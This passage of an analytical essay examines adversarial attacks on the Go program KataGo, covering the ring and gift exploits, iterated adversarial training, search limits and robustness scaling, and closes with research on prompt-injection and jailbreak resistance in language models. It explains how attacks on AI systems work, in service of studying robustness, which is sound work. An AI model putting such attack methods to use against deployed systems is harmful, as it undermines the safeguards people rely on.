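where Δ is the difference between the two value estimates. With the figures in the first row, this is √N / 10. The attack gets its first visit after about 1,250 simulations. A second attacking move needs about 1,250 visits to the first, even if Black always gives the same reply, and that takes about 160 million simulations. A third would need more than 10^18.

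With 4,096 visits, this simplified search would find a capture that was one unlikely move away but miss one that needed two. KataGo's estimates often follow a similar pattern, collapsing only one move before the capture. The real program sometimes detects the capture earlier, because its policy probabilities vary and its value output may begin to fall sooner. But according to Wang and colleagues, KataGo also lowers its estimate for moves it has not yet tried. The example leaves out this adjustment, which can delay the first visit to a move.

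Wu suggests in his comments under Du's study that miscounted eyes might explain why the value output stays so confident. He says that KataGo and the other programs appear to miscount eyes around a ring as well as liberties. Networks learn in training that a group with two eyes lives whatever surrounds it, so a network that counts one partial eye several times may treat the ring as permanently safe. An inflated liberty count should leave more doubt, because a group with many liberties can still lose to a stronger one. Wu recommends that researchers study eyes first, since the error should be easier to detect there.

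### How much more search helps

Wang and colleagues measured how often the cyclic adversary beat KataGo as they varied the amount of search KataGo used. The patched version of KataGo cannot pass prematurely.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
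| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The 95.7% result comes from a different version than the two results at higher visits, so 97.3% is the better baseline. At ten million visits, KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much as it did for that baseline, and the odds in the adversary's favour fell from 36:1 to about 2.6:1. This is a real improvement, but KataGo still lost most of the games, and ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

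The last two results come from few games. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 91% at one million visits and about 58% to 84% at ten million, so the difference between them could be chance. The ten-million-visit search also used 1,024 parallel threads rather than 10, and heavy parallelism can weaken a search slightly. The fall from 97.3%, however, is too large for chance to explain easily.

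Some of the fall in the adversary's win rate may come from its model of KataGo, which leaves out the search and so becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues saw signs that simulating even a little of the victim's search helps the adversary against opponents with many visits. An adversary with a better model might therefore win more often. The adversary's results were best when it used between 128 and 600 visits itself, and more ordinary search did not improve them.

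A similar attack on a different program supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy did not search and in 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

Search corrects some errors much more easily. A small amount of search stopped the pass attack, and search usually defeats the gift attack too. The consequences of these mistakes appear within a few moves, so search can find them without following a long series of replies that the network rates as pointless.

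### Whether the search can check the network

KataGo's search can correct the network's misjudgment of a group because it applies the rules of Go to simulated moves. When a simulated move fills the group's last liberty, the stones come off the simulated board, whatever the network estimated before. This is somewhat like checking the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler, which does not share the illusion. But the network also guides which moves the search examines, and it steers the search away from those that would lead to the capture.

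The best defense of the search comes from a participant in the discussion with Wu, who argues that tree search is supposed to be complete in the limit. With unlimited visits, it would eventually examine every relevant line and correct errors in the policy output. The formula supports this, because the bonus for a neglected move keeps growing with total visits. The adversary's lower win rates at one million and ten million visits suggest that some of this correction happens in practice, as does the transformer's recovery on a small test board when it searched more. Wang and colleagues call search "a valid tool" for robustness, though not a complete solution.

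This reply succeeds against the claim that the program's look-ahead is only pattern matching that looks like look-ahead, because the search uses the real rules and can overturn the network's judgement. The reply gives weaker support to the comparison with an illusion. A Go player who suspects that a group is in danger can ignore the rest of the board and count that one capturing race. KataGo mainly searches moves that its network already rates highly, so it searches the attack least when the network is most confidently wrong.

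Other programs check local fights more independently. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* examines solvers that try to prove whether a group lives or dies, using the part of the board relevant to its survival to limit the search. KataGo's ladder code is a simpler example of the same approach. For rings, the versions that lost to the adversary had only their general search, which can confirm the danger if it reaches the capture, but usually too late to save the group.

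## Whether the flaw can be trained away

More search does not reliably correct the network's judgement of rings, so KataGo's developers tried to correct the network itself. Training on rings should make ring attacks rare if the flaw is narrow, but attackers should keep finding new ways to win if the network relies on brittle pattern matching.

### KataGo's first repair

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Wu wrote the positions by hand, based on the adversary's strategy. They gave one side a real chance to capture the ring, which rarely happens in ordinary self-play.

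Wang and colleagues put the share of such games at 0.08%, while Wu mentions a few tenths of a percent in forum comments. Both figures are right, but they refer to different dates. Tseng and colleagues explain that the share started at 0.08% and grew as the developers added other kinds of ring found by online players. The developers kept the share small because they also wanted to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

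Even a tiny share of a training run this large contains many examples. KataGo's training data grew by about 266 million positions between the last network before the repair and the network of May 2023. If the special games produced as much data per game as the others, even 0.08% of that growth is more than 200,000 positions.

The repair took several hundred million training steps, but the original adversary rarely won afterward. Against the May 2023 network, it won none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 (5.8%) when KataGo used a single visit, which amounts to no search. Before the repair, it had won every game when KataGo played without search.

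Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against repaired networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used for the original attack, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 games, or 17.5%, though a sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, with a slightly different technique.

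The repair clearly helped. The adversary had won 97% of its games against the unrepaired program at 4,096 visits, but even after much more training, it won fewer than half against the repaired one. Wang and colleagues note that each gain in win rate also took more compute than before, and they think it plausible that much more training on rings would make KataGo impractical to exploit. In 2023, Wu said only that KataGo should be "partially resistant" to rings. But a program that had learned to count a ring's liberties correctly should not lose almost half its games to a small variation on an attack it had trained on.

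### Attacks on later networks

KataGo's developers kept the ring positions in the training run, which let researchers test whether more training on them would help. The December 2023 network had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much. Tseng and colleagues attacked both later networks.

The researchers trained the latest ring adversary for a further 1,098 GPU-days against the December network. It won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Nearly every time, it built the same shape inside the ring. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had reduced the number of attacks that work, so the adversary had to find a more specific one. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to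 3%, a faster decline than the one after the first repair.

Another adversary, which started from the same May 2023 attacker, then learned to make KataGo form an unusually large, oblong ring. The adversary won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its extra training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network it beat, and the researchers stopped while its win rate was still rising. The weakness existed before KataGo's latest round of training, since the same adversary won 35% of its games against the earlier December network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary that had trained against that network.

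At 4,096 visits, new attackers won 47%, 65% and 75% of their games against three networks, each better defended than the last. These results give little reason to think the remaining gaps were becoming hard to find. They don't show that KataGo was getting worse, because the networks' designs and the attackers' training also differed.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how Pelrine also learned both attacks. He failed more than twenty times with the first before he beat the December network at 512 visits. In the game he won, the move that threatened the ring also threatened to cut off a valuable tail of stones. He suspects that the attack works better when its decisive move also has an ordinary purpose. The large ring was much easier, and he won on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

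The second of these games suggests that the training had taught KataGo something about rings, but not enough to save this one. At move 142 it made an eye for its ring, an odd choice while points were still available elsewhere. Pelrine took this as a sign that the program had detected some danger. At move 232 KataGo could still have forced a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. It chose a different move, and Pelrine filled another liberty and captured the ring.

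### The gift attack

One adversary beat the December 2023 network without using rings. Tseng and colleagues wanted it to explore, so they started its training from an early version of the original adversary, saved before that program had learned to build rings. The new adversary learned to make KataGo give up two stones for nothing in return. It won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, more than that network needs to play at a superhuman level. Its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

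The attack depends on positional superko, a rule that prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones on the board. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are three neighbouring points along the edge. White's stones surround the row on the side of *x* and above *y*, and Black's surround *z*. KataGo is Black and has one stone on *y*, and *x* and *z* are empty.

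1. Black plays *x*. Its two stones there now have a single liberty, at *z*.
2. White plays *z* and captures both.
3. Black would like to play *y* and capture the white stone on *z*. This would leave one black stone on *y* and nothing on *x* or *z*, exactly as before the first move, so the rule forbids it.
4. Black has to play elsewhere. White plays *y* and has an eye at *x*.

If White's group already had one eye, it now has two and can never die. Another version of the rule, situational superko, forbids repeating a position only if the same player is to move. Black's recapture would be legal under that version, because it was Black's turn before the first move and would be White's turn after the third. Tseng and colleagues point out that Black's first move would still gain nothing.

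*Positional adversarial training* describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and kept making such offers. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, which meant that another offer there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344 and a similar one on the left side at move 366, and lost the game as a result.

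KataGo was trained under superko rules, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves that superko currently forbids. That input doesn't help when KataGo gives the stones away, because the recapture becomes illegal only after they have been captured. Wu found that changing the superko rule made no difference to the network's raw outputs in these positions. The rule almost never changes which move is right. The same shape also occurs in real games where the moves come in a different order and the gift is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralised from those cases.

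Wu distinguishes the gift attack from the ring attack because KataGo's mistake becomes clear within two or three moves, whereas the capture of a ring may be many moves away. A short search is therefore often enough to prevent the gift attack, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine managed the attack only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512. At those two settings, KataGo has to search the area enough to find the gift attractive, but not enough to discover what follows. The ring attack doesn't require this balance, since it works better the less KataGo searches the area around the ring.

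The flaw behind the gift attack was also easier to fix. Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the gift adversary then won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Proponents of the pattern-matching view can fairly count this as a second flaw with a similar origin, since the network again seems to have learned something that is nearly always right without learning the exception. But this flaw is much shallower and depends on an unusual rule.

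Targeted training had already corrected KataGo's weakness in the Flying Dagger opening. It suits both that opening and the gift exploit because the dangerous positions in each have so much in common. The Flying Dagger starts from a known sequence in one corner, and the gift needs one small shape. Rings come in many sizes and can form almost anywhere, so a set of chosen positions covers them less well.

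### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on chosen positions also requires somebody to notice the weakness first. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process with iterated adversarial training. They started from the unrepaired KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the current adversary until its results levelled off, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. After nine rounds, they tested the final version of KataGo.

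The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary, which was far more adversarial training than KataGo's official training had included. It played the other 82% against itself to keep up its general strength, but still became slightly weaker. At 4,096 visits, its rating was about 107 points below the unrepaired network's, though still clearly superhuman.

The defence worked against adversaries it had met. Each new defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and the final one also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. The defenders did not fall into the endless cycle of learning and forgetting that a commenter under Taran's post had imagined, partly because the games from earlier rounds stayed in the training data. Over the first four rounds, they also got steadily better against an adversary they had never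 played, the ring adversary that had trained on the December 2023 network. After that they stopped improving against it.

The final defender nevertheless lost to the adversary that trained against it in the ninth round. That adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues report that it beat the defender 90% of the time using 26% as much training compute. The 90% must refer to games with less search, since its win rate was only 59% at 4,096 visits. The 26% includes the compute used to train every earlier adversary in the series. The ninth round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, under 4% of the defender's total.

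The researchers also trained two adversaries without access to the intermediate defenders, which is closer to a real attacker's position. The first started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings, and it learned to build them anyway. It got KataGo to include bamboo joints in the ring. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a narrow gap. It is normally a secure connection, because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays the other. The adversary surrounded the ring and then threatened to split a joint. KataGo connected it, which used up one of the ring's liberties, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have escaped by capturing any of several stones that the adversary had left with one liberty.

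This adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The second, which started from the finished ring adversary and opened its games by passing several times, won 91% and 5%. The defence had thus made new attacks much less effective against a program that searches deeply, though the ninth-round adversary shows that they were still possible. The two failures at 4,096 visits are not conclusive either, because the original adversary, too, had made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly began to beat KataGo at high visits.

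| Defended network | New attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as share of network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 / 100,000 | 47% / 17.5% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
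| After nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Ring after opening passes | 512 / 4,096 | 91% / 5% | 9% |

The percentages in the table include the compute used to train the adversary that each attack started from. They also use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did. Calculated the same way, the original attack used 10% of KataGo's training compute rather than 14%.

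Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if nobody can lead it into a losing blunder that a human would not make, and none of these defended networks meets that standard. In the ring attacks, a person who took over from KataGo at the right moment could usually just capture the adversary's inner group, which has few liberties and cannot gain more. A person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat the others.

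Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect KataGo completely, because defending against any single attack takes little compute. Producing the attacks is harder, since over the nine rounds the adversaries needed eighteen times as much compute as the defenders. As alternatives, they suggest training methods that learn more from each attack, and defences that keep updating the program while someone is trying to exploit it.

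### One flaw or many

Whether these results show one flaw or several depends partly on how one groups the attacks. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the successful attackers as "qualitatively new". The final paper from largely the same team also stresses the differences between the attacks, but says most of the reliable ones belong to the same general class as the original attack.

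Wu puts more weight on what they have in common. In an online discussion of the results, he argued that the attack with the bamboo joints and the one on the transformer are both still ring attacks, and that the variant a particular adversary settles on doesn't mean much. Fights around rings can differ in a great many ways:

- how large the ring is, and how solidly its stones connect
- whether it has a large eye, a small eye or none
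- whether the group inside is dead, alive or unsettled
- whether the ring is racing against a group outside
- how many liberties each group has
- whether a ko is involved
- whether there is another ring inside the first.

Even eight such features with three possibilities each would give 6,561 kinds of fight. An adversary needs to find only one that KataGo misplays, and once it wins regularly, training gives it little added reward for finding others.

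Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and some are hard even for professionals. KataGo copes with them because self-play produces so many. Wu thinks the ring attacks work because too little of what the network learns from ordinary races carries over to rings, where it has far fewer examples. He expects "tons of flaws" to remain in ring positions, including some that people find simple.

His reply therefore helps the narrow-flaw view less than it might seem to. He places nearly all the trouble in one part of the game, but he also says that the network hasn't connected that part properly with the rest. A player with a general concept of a capturing race would not have to learn ring fights almost from scratch. Supporters of the narrow-flaw view can still claim that KataGo's failures cluster around rings, but not that its knowledge of races is sound and needs only a small correction.

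On this view, training on some rings should also have carried over to others. It did to a degree, as the improvement over the first four rounds shows, but not nearly enough to stop new attacks. The tiny share of ring positions in KataGo's official training might explain the shortfall there, but this is a less plausible explanation for the nine-round defender, which had played almost a fifth of its extra games against adversaries that specialised in rings.

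The networks kept failing after each repair, as the pattern-matching view implies, but the similarity of the failures fits that view less well. Every attack that reliably beat the repaired networks at high visits captured a ring, whereas attackers should be able to win in many unrelated ways if KataGo's knowledge of Go were only a patchwork of approximations. The ninth-round adversary also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, so two networks with different defences shared much of the same weakness. The partial carry-over to an unfamiliar adversary also fits badly with the strong version of the view.

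A contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* observed early on that every exploit up to then had involved a nameable concept, such as passing or rings, unlike the patterns of noise that fool image classifiers. KataGo might therefore learn the concepts one by one until no obvious weakness was left. The network would only need a roughly correct idea of each, since search could fill in the details. This argument fits the gift attack well, but so far it has not fit rings. The May 2024 network had trained on rings for well over a year and still lost more than half its games at 65,536 visits.

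The way the researchers searched may also partly explain why so many of the attacks use rings. Most of their adversaries started from one that already built rings, so they were likely to keep building them. Only two started from the earlier version that did not. One of these ended up building rings and the other arrived at the gift attack, but two cases are too few to show how common other flaws are.

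Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after a hand-written rule had blocked the pass attack, so one exploit can hide another. A similar rule for rings would make a better test than further training. Programmers could add code that checks capturing races around rings, much as KataGo's existing code checks ladders, and then train new adversaries from random starting weights. If the adversaries still won in ordinary fights at high visit counts, that would strongly support the pattern-matching view. If a serious effort produced no new exploit, the flaw would look narrow, even though it had been hard to train away. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

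### KataGo's defences in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. Stronger networks with a different design began to appear that month, but the researchers would have had to adapt their software to attack them. No published study appears to have trained a new adversary against a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026.

KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), which accompanied version 1.16.5 in May, lists bug fixes, faster training methods and experimental support for training transformers, but does not mention rings. This does not show that work on rings has stopped, because the notes mainly cover the software, and the choice of training positions belongs to a separate, continuing training run. The notes are also no longer current, since by August 2026 KaTrain, a program for reviewing Go games, came with KataGo 1.18.1.

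In October 2025, KataGo gained an optional feature that can help with blind spots. If a user explores a line of play and KataGo finds a strong move it had missed, the program can reuse that discovery when the user steps back to an earlier position. This partly addresses Cohen's complaint, but the feature was experimental and off by default, and it helps only after someone has led the search to the right line of play.

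Switching KataGo to a transformer could also change how it handles rings, but it probably wouldn't fix the flaw on its own, because the error persisted in the attack team's transformer and in the hybrid network from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024).

Morse said in 2026 that the well-known ring trick no longer works on KataGo. This is probably right, since the networks of 2023 and 2024 could already beat the original adversary. But those networks then lost to adversaries trained against them. Two more years of training may have made such an attack require much more compute against today's networks, but nobody has reported trying one.

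## Whether larger models and more computation bring robustness

Whether scaling makes programs like KataGo more robust depends on the kind of scaling. A developer can build a bigger network, give it more ordinary or adversarial training, or let the program compute for longer before each move. These four changes affect different parts of the program, and the two views of the ring error disagree about only some of them.

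### What each view predicts

| What grows | Pattern-matching view | Narrow-flaw view |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Average play improves much more than worst-case play | Rings stay a problem while they are rare in training |
| Ordinary training | Average play improves much more than worst-case play | Errors elsewhere decline, but rings stay a problem |
| Adversarial training | Repairs stop known attacks, and attackers find failures of new kinds | Remaining failures stay close to the original one and become harder to find |
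| Computation per decision | Little help where the network lacks the right concept | Helps once the search gets as far as the capture |

The pattern-matching and illusion views lead to nearly the same predictions about how a bigger network or more ordinary training would affect KataGo's play with ring-shaped groups. Under both views, the error can come from a scarcity of examples, and neither a bigger network nor more self-play adds many. So if a bigger KataGo still loses these groups, that isn't evidence against either view. If it stopped losing them without any special training, the strong version of the pattern-matching view would be hard to defend.

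The two views also overlap on computation per move, since both can accept that the search applies the real rules but lets the network choose what to examine. They disagree most clearly about adversarial training, where the kind of failure that remains afterward matters more than the win rate. Ordinary training provides a more limited test. If strong networks fail in fewer kinds of position than weak ones, their understanding is probably improving, even if they still lose to attacks that use rings of stones.

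### What KataGo's own growth shows

KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, so researchers can attack weak and strong versions of the same program. While training their adversary, Wang and colleagues tested it against three patched networks playing without search. The weakest had 6 blocks of layers and 45 million training steps, the next had 20 blocks and 5.3 billion steps, and the strongest had 40 blocks and 11.8 billion steps. The strongest needs about 48 times as much computation as the weakest to evaluate one position.

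Early on, the adversary beat the weakest network in a variety of positions where the network misjudged liberties. The team's Go expert could not describe a consistent strategy behind these wins, and the attacks worked poorly on the two stronger networks. Growth had apparently removed these scattered errors, which favours the narrow-flaw view. The evidence is modest because the adversary moved on to stronger opponents as it improved, and its training gave it no incentive to keep searching for such errors.

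The finished ring attack showed the reverse pattern, working well on the two stronger networks and poorly on the weakest. The weakest network was probably no better at detecting the danger. When the adversary's results against that network first began to fall, the expert noticed that the network made many needless defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, some of which happened to save the threatened group. Stronger players don't waste moves this way, so greater skill can remove an accidental protection.

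Results against the simple scripted opponents show progress more clearly. Without search or the patch, the 20-block network lost every game to the two scripts that placed stones at random, while the 40-block network won more than half. Much of this improvement must come from better passing decisions, since neither script threatened either patched network.

Larger networks showed no visible protection against the ring exploit. The adversary had never trained against KataGo's 60-block networks, which Wang and colleagues thought might be up to 150 rating points stronger than the 40-block one, but it won all 50 games against the last 60-block network released before ring positions were added to the training. That network used 200 visits, so the games don't show how it would have done with thousands of visits. The results also count against an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues, discussed by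 Wang and colleagues, that in real games like Go a ranking by general strength predicts results better as players improve.

Once KataGo's training included examples of rings, networks with 18, 40 and 60 blocks learned to resist the original adversary at roughly the same rate per new row of training data. However, the range of sizes was narrow, and the number of blocks is a poor measure of capacity because the 18-block design has wider and more complex blocks.

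The attacks were also partly specific to each network. After the adversary retrained against a repaired 60-block network, its win rate against the old 40-block network at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 56%. Against an 18-block network at the same visit count, the adversary won only 13% of games. An attacker may therefore have to use more compute after each new release, even if the new network is no more robust.

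Adam Gleave, who managed the project, described in an online discussion how the results had changed his mind. When he started, about half the people who commented on the project told him he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, and the other half told him one obviously existed. He thought one was likely but didn't know how hard it would be to find. He also knew that scale had improved robustness in some cases, such as image classifiers that became harder to fool after training on more data. After the experiments, he expected scale to improve robustness less than he had before. The evidence supports no more than this change in degree, because KataGo's networks grew in size and in training at the same time.

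### A theorem about size and smoothness

There is also a mathematical argument that networks may need to be far larger before they can be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by how sharply a function's output can change when its input changes slightly. A function *f* has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs *x* and *x′*,

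|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

and L is the smallest number for which this holds. A small L means that no slight change to an input can alter the output much.

A model with *n* parameters can usually fit *n* training examples, just as *n* unknowns are enough to solve *n* equations. Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting them smoothly takes many more. If each example consists of *d* numbers and the model has *p* parameters, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

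L ≥ (ε / σ) · √(nd / p)

Here σ² is the noise in the answers, the part that the inputs do not determine, and ε is how far the model's average squared training error falls below σ². With only *n* parameters, L must be at least about √d, which is 100 for inputs of 10,000 numbers. The bound falls to a constant only when *p* reaches about *n* × *d*.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and it has three further conditions:

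- The model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter is enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The answers contain some noise, and the model fits the training examples more closely than that noise would allow an ideal predictor to do.

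The proof starts with one smooth function and random answers of +1 and −1. Isoperimetry forces the function to be nearly constant, so it can't give +1 on many inputs and −1 on many others. The probability that it matches all n random answers is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the probability that any of them matches is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). That probability is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

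The result gives only a necessary condition for smoothness, so a large model can still be far from smooth. For suitable data, a smooth fit exists at about *n* × *d* parameters, but ordinary training may not find it.

Bubeck and Sellke also apply the formula to real images, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they replace the 784 pixels of each image with an effective dimension of between 15 and 150, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows. The formula then gives one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments, networks had become robust at between 200,000 and three million parameters. For ImageNet, a set of 14 million photographs, the formula gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that researchers had trained for robustness had at most about one billion.

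Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) later dropped the isoperimetry condition in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* and obtained a weaker bound of about √(n/p) for any data within a bounded space. They also proved that no model of any size can fit the examples smoothly when their number grows fast enough compared with the dimension. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that others have extended such results to the error measures common in classification.

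### Whether the theorem covers rings

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, applied this argument to Go in a comment on the attack. KataGo and similar programs have about 0.1 billion parameters. Branwen roughly guessed that they may be a thousand times too small to lose most of their adversarial weaknesses, assuming that Go is about as hard as ImageNet and that robustness on ImageNet requires about 100 billion parameters.

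The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 2.9 billion rows of data, which allows a more direct estimate. A Go board has 361 points. The table shows how large a network must be before each version of the bound stops ruling out a smooth fit, again leaving out constants.

| Basis for the estimate | Parameters needed | Multiple of 0.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Go as hard as ImageNet (Branwen) | 100 billion | 1,000 |
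| n × d, with d = 361 | about 1,000 billion | about 10,000 |
| n × d, with an effective dimension of 36 | about 100 billion | about 1,000 |
| n alone, from the bound without isoperimetry | about 3 billion | about 30 |

Branwen's figure is within this range, but the range is so wide that the agreement means little. Positions from the same game also resemble one another, so they aren't the independent examples the theorem requires. Nobody has shown that Go positions satisfy isoperimetry.

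Smoothness is also a poor measure of good judgement in Go. One extra liberty can decide a race between two large groups, so a single stone can sharply change the correct evaluation. A perfect player's value output would therefore have a large Lipschitz constant in such positions. An image classifier, by contrast, should never change its label from cat to dog because of a few faint changes to the pixels.

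KataGo's error on rings is largely a failure to react. Its estimated chance of winning stays near 99% for most of the hundred or more moves the adversary needs to surround the ring. The theorem concerns functions that change too much between nearby inputs. It doesn't limit how wrong a smooth function can be in a region with few training examples, and the adversary leads KataGo into such a region through a long series of legal moves.

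One finding does resemble the theorem's subject. When Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone, KataGo's evaluation jumped although almost nothing of importance had changed. But KataGo misjudged only the closed ring, and a network that also misjudged the broken one would be smoother but play worse.

The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that a KataGo network a thousand times larger would handle rings. Such a network might still handle them, because David Wu's hypothesis implies that counting liberties correctly around a loop takes more of a network's capacity than the shortcut does, and a huge network would have capacity to spare. Its training would still need to include enough ring positions to favor the correct method over the shortcut.

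### Larger language models

Language models come in a much wider range of sizes than Go networks, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. They trained most of the models to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, then used automated attacks that added text to each input to change the model's answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the original input correctly, so that ordinary classification errors would not be mistaken for a lack of robustness.

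Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When the models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam classification, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no clear difference. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a separate finding that models with more pretraining compute tended to do worse on tests of jailbreak resistance.

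Adversarial training worked much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attackers' success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more total compute, because each example takes more to process. They kept any initial advantage but did not increase it.

The most relevant result for Go is that, after the same kind of training, larger models resisted a wider range of attacks they had not trained on, though not all of them. Howe and colleagues trained language models to resist text added at the end of an input, then moved the added text to a point 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted text added at the very beginning.

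Adversarial training has a comparable record with images. Zaremba and colleagues describe a network of about one billion parameters that trained on some five billion examples. It classified 71% of ImageNet pictures correctly under attack and 84% without one, an improvement of more than ten percentage points over earlier work. The project scaled both the network and the adversarial data, so it doesn't show how much size alone helped. It also defended against tiny changes to pixels, whose limits the researchers knew in advance, whereas KataGo's developers could not list every kind of ring fight.

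### More computation before each decision

More search made KataGo lose less often, but win rates can't show whether it judged rings better or merely avoided forming them. Wang and colleagues therefore tested it on ten positions from games that an earlier version of the adversary had won, each taken from KataGo's last chance to save the game. With 1,600 visits, KataGo preferred a losing move in all ten. Its judgement improved with more search, and it found a winning move in two of the positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

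The adversary also adapted to stronger search by setting longer traps. In 25 of its wins against the weaker search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 wins against KataGo with ten million visits. A slightly longer trap can cancel a large increase in search if the network gives each attacking move a very low probability. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five decisive positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

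Language models use extra computation differently, by writing out more intermediate reasoning before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2024, which had no adversarial training against the attacks. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a passage that the attacker controlled. As the model reasoned longer, the attacks sometimes succeeded more often at first, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow them. With enough reasoning, their success rate fell towards zero for any fixed effort by the attacker. The same usually happened when a web page contained misleading instructions.

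Extra reasoning gave little protection when the rules were unclear. If an attacker could reword a harmful request until it looked like an ordinary question, thinking longer did not help the model refuse it. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't make a vague law clear.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, so the number only about doubled. The improvement was also uneven, with averages of 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at the three levels between.

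Go has perfectly clear rules, so on this evidence extra computation should work well there. The results probably differ because the systems use computation differently. A reasoning model can in principle state a rule and check the case against it, whereas KataGo spends extra visits mostly on moves its network already rates highly. We therefore can't conclude from the language-model results that more search would make KataGo robust, or from KataGo's failure that reasoning is useless as a defence.

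Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning, but only if the attacker has no access to it. When the intermediate steps were exposed, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data, and that models that are already fairly robust therefore gain the most.

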